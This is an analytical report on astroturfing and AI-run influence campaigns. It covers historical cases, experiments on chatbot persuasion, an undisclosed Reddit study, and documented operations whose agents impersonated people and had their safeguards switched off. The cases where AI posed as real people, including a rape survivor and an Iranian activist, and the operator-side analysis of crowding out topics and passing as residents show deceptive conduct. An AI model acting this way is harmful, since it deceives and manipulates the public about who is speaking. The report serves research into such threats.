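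People's trust in an institution such as a supreme court or a national broadcaster takes years to build, and agents cannot supply it. They could forge a ruling or a news report, which might work until the real institution denied it. The denial would usually come quickly on well-known matters, but a false notice from a town's parks office might go uncorrected for longer. Agents can more easily amplify a genuine decision by publicizing it and describing it as the start of a trend. They could also try to influence the institution itself, which would then speak with its own authority.

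Agents can directly impose some social penalties. Hostile replies are unpleasant whether or not people wrote them, and a complaint from an invented person can still get someone fired. Agents cannot refuse a marriage or leave a neighbour out of a barbecue, though they may persuade real people to do so. They have even less influence on economic incentives. If Bossen and Gates are right about the villages, foot-binding ended when the yarn a girl spun no longer sold for more than the cotton it was made from, which invented families could not have changed.

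## Campaigns that faked public support before generative AI

Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means presenting a centrally organised campaign as spontaneous public support. The campaigners hide behind people who seem to speak for themselves, whereas the anti-foot-binding societies and the Harvard School of Public Health campaigned under their own names. An American tobacco company, the Chinese government and a Russian organisation close to the state all tried astroturfing before language models could write a convincing post.

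Astroturfing misleads people about who is speaking and why, so every word of the message itself can be true. Suppose a dog-food company wants dogs allowed off the lead in the town park. Buying a banner on a forum is advertising, and readers know that somebody paid for it. Arguing for the change under the company's own name is open advocacy. If a dog owners' club asks its members to write to the parks office, it is mobilising them, and the office can fairly count their letters as long as the writers hold the view. The company is astroturfing if it invents the letter writers or secretly founds the club. The publicist Edward Bernays specialised in such clubs. According to *Edward Bernays* (Mostegel, 2019), one of them, the Temperature Research Foundation, looked independent but existed only for publicity.

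A campaign is harder to classify when a hidden sponsor recruits people who sincerely agree. One test is whether the audience would lower its estimate of public support if it knew about the sponsor.

### Torches of Freedom

Bernays's most famous campaign is an example. According to the American Historical Association (2017), by 1929 American women could smoke at home and in places such as hotel lobbies without causing offence, but not on the street. George Washington Hill, whose American Tobacco Company made Lucky Strike cigarettes, asked Bernays to change that. Bernays had his secretary, Bertha Hunt, pose as a women's rights advocate. She sent debutantes a telegram inviting them to fight "another sex taboo" by lighting a "torch of freedom" on Fifth Avenue on Easter Sunday. About ten women did so. Hunt told a reporter that she had thought of the march after a man asked her to put out her cigarette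 because it embarrassed him. Mostegel writes that no newspaper named Bernays or the tobacco company.

Bernays later wrote that the march had shown how a dramatic appeal, spread by the media, could break down age-old customs. Brandt (1996), in *Recruiting Women Smokers*, accepts that the march started a national debate. According to *The Birth of Modern Public Relations*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, men-only smoking rooms in New York theatres began to admit women within weeks. But Brandt mentions a New York theatre that had already opened a smoking lounge for women in 1922.

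Murphree, of the University of Southern Mississippi, studied the march using more than 250 newspaper articles. Most of the hundreds of clippings in Bernays's scrapbooks are the same few wire stories reprinted in different towns, and many journalists recognized the march as a publicity stunt. She also found that historians had generally relied on Bernays as their only source, so much of the march's reputation comes from his own account, which he had a commercial interest in promoting.

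Women's smoking was already rising before the Easter 1929 march. *Mixed messages for women* (Ernster, 1985) reports that women smoked 5% of American cigarettes in 1923, 12% in 1929 and at least 14% in 1931. Their share rose by about 1.2 percentage points a year before the march and about one point a year after it. These are rough estimates, and a 1926 text reproduced in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Marlboro Cigarettes* had already put women's share at 15%. Still, none of the figures shows a jump after the march.

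There were also many other causes. Women had taken up smoking during the First World War, some colleges had begun to allow it, and cigarette companies had advertised directly to women since 1927. *Fortune* magazine, quoted in *Signed, sealed and delivered*, traced the start of women's public smoking to Lucky Strike's 1927 advertisements, in which actresses praised the brand. The injunctive norm against women smoking in public also largely persisted. In a 1930s survey of 500 people cited by Ernster, 81% of the women still disapproved of the practice.

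*An Analysis of the Smoking Debate ahead of Bernays' 'Torches of Freedom'* (Topic, 2021) examines 294 *New York Times* articles from 1870 to 1929 and concludes that Bernays took up an existing dispute about women's equality and did not manipulate women into smoking. The paper is convincing that he took up an existing dispute, but this doesn't rule out manipulation, since a company can exploit a real grievance and still deceive people about who is complaining.

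### China's government commenters

Unlike Bernays, who needed one secretary and a few volunteers, the Chinese government has used a large part of its own staff. Chinese internet users call its undercover commenters the "50-cent party", because of a rumour that they earn 50 Chinese cents per post. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) studied 2,341 emails that an anonymous blogger had published from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. In many of the emails, officials claimed credit for posts they had written. The researchers extracted 43,757 posts, more than 99% of which came from over 200 government offices, including the tax and sports bureaus. The researchers found no sign of bots or of payment per post.

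The researchers then searched 100 other counties for accounts that, like many of Zhanggong's fake ones, had interacted with the local government's page and had ten or fewer followers. To check the method, they posed as ordinary citizens and asked account holders in private messages whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance". Among those who replied, 59% of the suspected commenters said yes, compared with 57% of known commenters from the emails and 19% of ordinary users. Only 6.5% replied, but the similar rates among suspected and known commenters are some evidence that the method worked.

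Journalists and most scholars had believed that the commenters argued with the government's critics. Other internet users had believed this too, judging by the people they accused of belonging to the 50-cent party.

| Type of post | By people accused online | In the leaked emails | By suspected accounts in other counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerleading (patriotism, heroes, slogans) | 5% | 80% | 64% |
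| Praise or suggestions without argument | 22% | 14% | 9% |
| Factual reporting | 8% | A few per cent | 18% |
| Argument on disputed issues | 36% | Almost none | 4% |
| Taunting of foreign countries | 29% | Almost none | 4% |

The well-known estimate of 448 million posts a year comes from scaling up Zhanggong:

1. The emails contain 30,215 posts from one year. They mention only 202 of the 1,031 fake accounts that the researchers found in the district, so they multiplied the posts by 1,031/202 to get 154,216.
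2. They divided this by the district's estimated number of internet users, which gives 0.53 posts per user.
3. They applied this rate to Jiangxi, the surrounding province, and then applied Jiangxi's rate to China's 618 million internet users.

The rate rises to 0.73 in the last step because King and colleagues assume about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi when they scale up to the province, but 14.68 million when they scale up to the country. This is reasonable if Zhanggong also had fewer users than national averages imply. If it didn't, the total would be about 328 million. Either way, if Zhanggong's officials posted twice as often as those elsewhere, the true total would be half the estimate.

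More than half of the estimated posts were on government websites. The other 212 million were scattered among about 80 billion posts on commercial sites, or roughly one in 380. (The paper gives one in 178, which compares all 448 million posts with the same total.) So few posts would hardly be noticeable if they were spread evenly, but they came in bursts. Shortly after riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the district office circulated an email at 5:30 p.m. that highlighted popular posts about the events. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development.

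King and colleagues infer that the posts were meant to distract people from anything that might lead them to protest in the streets. The Shanshan burst fits this explanation well, as does one after a railway station explosion in Urumqi, but the two make up only about a tenth of the posts. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, praised martyrs around the Qingming festival, when families honour the dead. King and colleagues note that the festival has often been an occasion for protest. But officials with a quota to fill might also write about martyrs on a day for honouring the dead. The evidence that the commenters avoided argument is therefore stronger than the evidence about why they avoided it. The study also did not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

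### Crowding out a subject

Persuasion changes what a reader thinks about a subject, while crowding out makes her less likely to come across it. Suppose a loose dog bites a child, and 20 of the forum's 100 posts that day are about the bite. A resident who reads 20 posts at random will see about four of them, and has less than a 1% chance of seeing none. If agents add 300 cheerful posts about the summer fair, she will see one post about the bite on average, and her chance of seeing none rises to about 35%.

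The agents have not said anything false or defended loose dogs. A poll on whether dogs should be on leads might find no change, because the campaign targeted what people talk about. Exposing the agents later would not help much, since a resident who learns that the posts about the fair were fake still hasn't read about the bite. A resident who did read about it has less reason to assume that her neighbours did, which matters if she is wondering whether anyone would join her at a protest outside the parks office.

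Arguing with complaints about the bite could draw more attention to them. Each reply from an agent would keep people discussing the subject, and many forums would move the thread to the top of the page. King and colleagues similarly argue that people end ordinary quarrels more easily by changing the subject than by answering back.

A single post may be enough to persuade people if it is good. Crowding out a subject takes many posts relative to the number of genuine ones in the same place at the same time, though these posts can be dull.

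### Russia's Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, ran accounts that impersonated Americans before the 2016 presidential election. US investigators concluded that it wanted to help Donald Trump and divide the electorate. About 32 million American Twitter users may have had at least one of its posts in their feeds, according to *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023).

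Their study followed 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling company YouGov surveyed them three times between April 2016 and the eve of the election, and again afterwards about how they voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and identified those from accounts Twitter had linked to the agency. They then tested whether people with more of these posts in their feeds changed their views more.

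Exposure was uneven. One per cent of respondents, about 15 people, received 70% of the agency's posts, and 10% received 98%. Strong Republicans, who mostly supported Trump already, received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of about four of the agency's posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, though the typical respondent's feed contained none from the agency.

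Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their ideology or how far apart they thought the candidates were. They could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect, for 17 of these 18 measures. Their central estimate for votes was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

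Trump won Wisconsin, one of several states that Hillary Clinton needed, by 0.77 points. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as other people, and Wisconsin was typical, a shift of 0.78 points among them, the top of the interval, would have changed the state's margin by about 0.3 points. This counts each voter who switches from one candidate to the other as a two-vote change in the margin. On these figures, the Twitter campaign alone is unlikely to have decided the election.

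The study's limitations matter more for social norms than for the election result. Its questions covered people's own views and the candidates, but not what people thought other Americans believed, so it could not have detected a change in perceived norms. It included only Twitter, not Facebook or the hacking of emails. Exposure wasn't random, and the data showed which posts were in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. Since most of the posts went to a few committed partisans, the results also provide little evidence about how heavy exposure would affect undecided people.

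The agency may also have aimed to spread distrust, which is why Schroeder and colleagues decline to call the operation a complete failure. Eady and colleagues suggest that its largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, and so make them doubt the election.

### Limits that AI agents remove, and limits that remain

AI agents would remove most of the limits that came from labour. The emails show that Zhanggong's 200 offices produced an average of 83 posts a day, which a handful of agents could match. About 25,000 agents, each posting 50 times a day, could match the national estimate of 1.2 million posts a day. Language would also be less of an obstacle. The Russian agency needed staff who could pass as Americans, while a language model can write fluently for dozens of countries.

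Coordination would also become easier. Zhanggong's officials reported hundreds of posts two and a half hours after the first email about Shanshan, and agents could do the same work in minutes. An operator who works alone also has fewer people who might reveal the campaign. King and colleagues could study the Chinese programme only because hundreds of officials had to report their work by email.

But the Russian agency lacked readers more than it lacked posts. One per cent of its accounts supplied 89% of its content in respondents' feeds, so most of its accounts had almost no audience, and adding more like them would have achieved little. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposure came through retweets, mostly by ordinary users. AI agents can retweet one another as often as they like, but those retweets reach only people who follow the agents or are shown their posts by the ranking algorithm,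 and those people have limited time to read them.

Agents might find a more receptive audience than the Russian accounts, which reached committed partisans. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to map social networks and join communities that are open to their message. But undecided people are easier to find than to persuade. American campaigns have money, native speakers and detailed voter data, yet Eady and colleagues cite experiments in which online advertisements and campaign videos shifted votes by only about 0.7 percentage points. Targeted advertisements on issues such as immigration changed opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations. If agents' posts work like advertisements, a foreign operator who used agents to overcome limits of labour and language would at best have about as much influence as an ordinary campaign.

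Conversations with agents may persuade people better than advertisements do, and the false appearance of a majority can silence people without persuading them. Enough posts can also crowd out a subject without persuading anyone, and agents can produce posts cheaply. At their average pace, Zhanggong's offices would have needed three to four days to write the 300 posts about the summer fair.

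## Persuasion by AI in conversation, and what it adds up to

A resident who argues with one of the forum's 70 agents gets an answer to her own objection, which an advertisement can't offer. If she writes that a loose dog once knocked over her son, the agent can ask how old he was, cite figures on dog bites and suggest fenced hours for families. Experiments suggest that such conversations can change opinions more than campaign advertisements do, at least for a while and among people who agree to talk. The effect on a whole society depends on how many people have these conversations and how much of the change lasts.

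### What a shift of ten points means

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot, and rate it again. Researchers randomly assign each participant to a chatbot that tries to persuade them or one that talks about something unrelated. Suppose the statement is about loose dogs, and the average rating rises from 40 to 52 among people who discussed it and from 40 to 42 among people who discussed recycling instead. The effect of the persuasion is 10 points, because ratings rose 2 points without it.

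An average shift on a 0-to-100 opinion scale doesn't show how many people changed sides. If 200 residents' views are spread evenly across the scale, a ten-point shift moves 20 of them past the midpoint, but if they all start at 20, it moves nobody past it. Other experiments measure the share of people who support a policy, so a ten-point effect there means ten more supporters in every hundred people. News reports often describe both effects in "points".

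### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. In each conversation, a model argued for one side of one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message written by the same model.

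The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive. One method used a reward model, a second AI system trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one to send. The table shows how much each change added to effects that were otherwise about 7 to 11 points.

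| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A reward model picks the replies of open models | 2.3 |
| A reward model picks the replies of commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

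The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text. A reward model also made a small open model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. An operator therefore doesn't need the largest model to persuade people.

The small gain from personal information is at odds with the common fear that AI will exploit each voter's particular weaknesses. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either. This conflicts with the *Science* result, but Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample and so a better chance of detecting a three-point difference.

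Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with fact-checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects between conditions. But the claims also became less accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make things up produced more false claims without making it more persuasive. With every setting chosen for maximum effect, the estimated shift was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conditions were inaccurate.

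Asking a model for more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four models. It made three slightly more persuasive, but cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. They also compared chatbots with a campaign video. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents rose by 20.3 percentage points with the chatbots and 13.5 with the video. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the chatbot alone, so the video probably did better per minute of a voter's attention.

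### AI against trained persuaders

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited skilled persuaders and paid them to win. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Participants chatted by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
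|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. This didn't reliably improve their results. Among people who opposed the position at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

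The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The experiment blocked pasting, so the human persuaders couldn't use prepared text.

A covert agent posing as a neighbour would soon arouse suspicion if it answered every post within a second and at 300 words. To pass for a resident, it would have to reply more slowly and briefly, and may therefore lose most of its advantage over a skilled person. Even so, its operator would have the equivalent of an elite debater in every thread, which no town campaign could afford to hire.

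In September 2026 the researchers asked participants about the same issues again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect is small, but it is hard to attribute to participants saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

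In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but the later study found that about 14% remained. The loss may therefore slow over time, although the two studies used different models and issues.

### Votes, signatures and donations

Opinions on a policy may be easier to move than a choice between candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). In the American experiment, 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). The chatbots had instructions to be respectful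 and rely on facts.

A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale in about six minutes of conversation. Bailey and Torres (2025) write in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that this is roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Canada and Poland, the shift was about ten points among voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Lin and colleagues found that around a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

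A Trump voter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale where 100 means certain support for Harris will still vote for Trump. The result matters mainly for people near the middle, and David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect". Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so they may have been warier than a resident chatting with a supposed neighbour.

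Chatbots may get people to act without changing their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, in which chatbots urged people to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear war to the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to open a separate page and enter their name and email address. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, these conversations increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

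Telling the AI to use facts was among the best instructions for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign the petition. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of strategies that included asking people to plan when and how they would act. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

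Hackenburg and colleagues also report no correlation between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, but this is weak evidence because the second experiment had only eight conditions. The observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The difference in who responded is better evidence that persuading people and mobilising them are separate tasks.

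Chatbots can raise money too. In the study of expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by 21 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

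### An undisclosed test on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike the participants above, had not agreed to take part in a study. The test took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The researchers posted more than a thousand AI-written comments without telling users or moderators. In some, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

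According to the researchers' draft, personalised comments earned deltas about 18% of the time and generic ones about 17%. Comments from a model trained to imitate the forum's successful commenters earned deltas 9% of the time, compared with about 3% for human users. After the moderators revealed the experiment and users protested, the researchers decided not to publish.

The draft can't show that AI was six times as persuasive as people, because nobody assigned posts at random to human or AI commenters, and the human figure includes hurried comments. A delta may mark a small concession, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone's new view lasted. The posters had also asked for counterarguments, which few people do. The results do show that AI accounts took part in a real community for months and that members credited them with changing their views. The difference between personalised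 and generic comments was tiny, which is consistent with the *Science* study.

The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, and the researchers' instructions to the model falsely stated that users had consented. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the test unrealistic, that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the risk was low. But they couldn't know who was reading, and a user who had been raped might have confided in the account posing as a survivor. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used posts from the same forum to study persuasion without experimenting on its members.

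### Reach, engagement, effect and persistence

A simple product turns results from single conversations into an estimate for a population:

people changed = people reached × share who engage × effect × share that lasts

In this formula, the effect is the share of people who change sides after a conversation, so a shift on a 100-point scale can't be entered directly.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how many people responded to a real advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. In their survey experiment, a conversation raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards and 5 points about a month later. They estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million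 Americans would lead to 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 lasting changes of opinion, or about one for every 2,300 people reached.

They estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertisements. This comparison heavily favours chatbots because it assumes that they work as well in real life as in the survey, while videos keep only 1% of their survey effect, the lowest guess among 12 experts. The experts' median guess was 14%, which would reduce the cost of videos to about $7 per person persuaded.

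The next table gives a worked example with pessimistic and optimistic values, from an operator's point of view. The pessimistic engagement rate comes from the Meta advertisement, and the optimistic one applies if the operator can join conversations people are already having. The optimistic effect is close to the 2026 result on immigration, and the pessimistic one is smaller because the public may be harder to persuade than paid volunteers. The share of the effect that lasts is roughly what was found after ten months in the pessimistic case and after one month in the optimistic case.

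| | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| Share who engage | 0.9% | 20% | 22 |
| Share of those who change sides | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| Share of changes that last | 14% | 40% | 3 |
| People changed | 6 | 160,000 | About 25,000 |

Reach and engagement account for a 2,200-fold difference, while effect and persistence account for an 11-fold one. Doubling any factor doubles the result, so reach and engagement dominate only because they can vary far more. The exact ratios depend on the values chosen, but Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the pattern is general. Some content reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but hardly any is tens of times as persuasive. By the *Science* study's estimate, training a leading model with ten times the computing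 power would make it about 15% more persuasive, and an operator could gain as much by reaching 15% more people.

The formula gives a larger effect for actions than for opinions, because a signature doesn't fade. The 900 conversations in the pessimistic case would leave only six people with a changed opinion. If people responded as they did in the first petition experiment, the same conversations would produce about 115 extra signatures. In a crowd like Granovetter's, where people sign once enough others have, those signatures could lead to many more. The formula leaves out this spread and the silencing effect of an apparent majority. It also leaves out opponents, who could hold the same kind of conversations for the other side and cancel much of the effect.

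### Who will listen

The main dispute is about whether people would engage with a persuasive AI outside a study. Sceptics point out that participants in these studies are paid for their attention, while a voter can close the window. The 0.9% response to the Meta advertisement supports them, especially as the advertisement offered money. But engagement is no obstacle with people who already talk to chatbots by choice. Hundreds of millions now do so every week, sometimes about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in the study of expert persuaders.

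Both sides can be right because they have different operators in mind. A campaign with its own chatbot still has to find an audience, which the company that trains a popular chatbot already has. The optimistic engagement rate is therefore most realistic for that company, or for someone who secretly gains control of its system, a danger that Chen and colleagues raise.

The forum's agents are somewhere in between. They don't have to invite anyone to talk to a chatbot, since they can reply to a neighbour who is already complaining about dogs. In one of the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot was no more persuasive when it claimed to be human than when it said it was an AI, so hiding that they are AIs may help agents mainly by getting them into conversations. Agents could also return to the same person every week, which might keep an effect from fading, but the experiments described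 here tested only single conversations.

The evidence from the 2026 elections so far consists mostly of reports that campaigns use AI, with little measurement of its effects. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports of AI systems that hold text conversations with voters, and cite a case study of the Wisconsin Supreme Court election by the company Convos. But Convos has a product to sell, and a candidate's victory can't show how people would have voted without the messages. A campaign could measure the effect on turnout by leaving a random tenth of voters off its contact list and using public records to compare their turnout with everyone else's.

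## What AI-run influence campaigns have achieved so far

Since 2023, AI companies, journalists and researchers have exposed many campaigns that used language models to influence the public. Most reached few people. The ones that spread furthest relied on a radio station, outside editors or employees who didn't know whom they worked for. Campaigns with a thousand fake accounts drew little attention.

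### How much of the work AI does

An influence campaign has to choose an audience, create identities, produce content, put it in front of people, talk to those who respond and find out what worked. AI now plays some part in all of these stages, but the five covert campaigns that OpenAI reported in May 2024 had used its models mainly to write posts and comments, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

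Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine campaigns that used its Claude models. A *New York Times* investigation from September 2026, republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes several more that AI agents ran. The examples in the table come from these two sources.

| Stage | What AI has done | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an audience | Helped build a system that profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies | Chose the country and the side |
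| Creating identities | Opened networks of fake accounts | Set up the agents and switched off their safeguards |
| Producing content | Wrote invented news for rural Bangladesh, 15 headlines and three stories at a time | Decided which party to support |
| Distribution | Coordinated posts across accounts | Supplied radio stations and advertising money |
| Talking to people | Posed as a real Iranian activist in live chats with his contacts | Told the AI whom to imitate |
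| Measuring results | Built dashboards that counted views and likes | Set targets for the counts |

The campaigns in the *Times* investigation come closest to a swarm. Their operators in Iran, China and Israel downloaded Chinese open models, which anyone can modify and run on their own computers. OpenAI and Anthropic can ban a customer, but no company can shut down an open model that runs on someone else's computer. Hundreds of agents built on the Chinese models opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with posts about politics. US officials said this was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

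Meta reported something similar in August 2026, saying that AI was now "embedded within automated systems that can produce, adapt, and distribute content". It mentioned Iranian and Israeli campaigns but gave no details. People still set the goals of these campaigns, so they were not the fully autonomous swarms that Schroeder and colleagues treat as speculative. The *Times*'s sources also called the campaigns crude.

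### The Breakout Scale

Breakout is the spread of a campaign's content from its own accounts into real communities and media. Investigators usually rate it on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, later an investigator at OpenAI, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The table applies the scale to the campaign for loose dogs.

| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
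| One | One community on one platform | The posts stay in the town forum |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | Parents' groups on the same site repeat them |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Parents and joggers share them on Facebook and TikTok |
| Four | Mainstream media | The local paper runs a story |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people spread it | A television presenter backs loose dogs |
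| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, such as violence | The council suspends the lead rule |

The scale measures how far content spreads, which can differ greatly from how many people believe it. For example, a local paper could put the campaign in Category Four by exposing it as a fraud.

Investigators also apply the scale inconsistently. CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Category Three campaign as one with some signs of breakout to authentic audiences. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi campaign the same rating because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they spread beyond the channels that posted them. A one-category difference between two companies' reports is therefore weak evidence that one campaign spread further than the other.

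### Many accounts and few readers

OpenAI published its own cases in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). The next table lists them with some of Anthropic's.

| Campaign | Accounts or outlets | Observed reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Posts written in batches of 50 | None beyond the network and local influencers | One |
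| Two Chinese campaigns about US technology policy | Small sets of X accounts | Little or no engagement | One |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | No sign of breakout | Two |
| French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | Little engagement with most of the content | Two |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 accounts and a front charity | Several platforms, wider attention unconfirmed | Three |
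| Russian campaign in the Central African Republic | A radio station and Telegram channels | Daily FM broadcasts | Four |
| Iranian articles about the US-Iran war | Seven invented journalists | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | Four |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | A fake research centre | Fact-checks and official denials | Five |

A Turkish technology company sold the Malaysian platform as a service. Its dashboard let users set how many artificial views a politician should receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. The dashboard reported millions of views for another official's account, but Anthropic could not verify these numbers, and a company that sells influence has an incentive to display large ones. Even if the numbers were accurate, they would show only that the platform's accounts had raised the view counts, though higher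 counts might still matter if a ranking algorithm or a reader treated them as a sign of popularity.

The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took different political sides for different audiences, sometimes rewriting the same story to support opposing sides. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Matching articles from several of the network's 70 newsrooms would look like independent confirmation to a reader who found them, but few readers seem to have found any of the sites.

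The two Chinese campaigns complained about the electricity used by data centres and about US tariffs. Americans were already arguing about both, and OpenAI found no sign that the campaigns shifted opinion. OpenAI has a stake in the matter, because it needs data centres and some of the accounts spread false claims about leaks of ChatGPT users' data. That makes its finding of almost no effect more credible, since a bigger threat would have helped its case. The report provides no evidence that Americans who object to data centres got their views from China.

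The agent-run campaigns have no Breakout ratings, and there is little public evidence of their reach. Iran's accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and had nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026. Some followers may have been fake, and many real ones may never have seen a post. Before the 2016 election, posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency may have reached about 400 times as many people on Twitter as Iran's accounts had followers, though this compares people who could have seen a post with people who followed an account.

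In Israel, agents run by IntelEye, a firm founded by former employees of the spyware company NSO Group, posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the national election. US officials described a campaign with thousands of accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post's (2026) summary of the investigation, co-founder Maor Sellek said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments had not boosted engagement much. He described the project as defensive research into how people could misuse AI models, which gives him a motive to play down its effects. But the failure of about nine in ten accounts suggests that even an operator with capable agents can struggle to keep accounts online.

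### Campaigns that borrowed an audience

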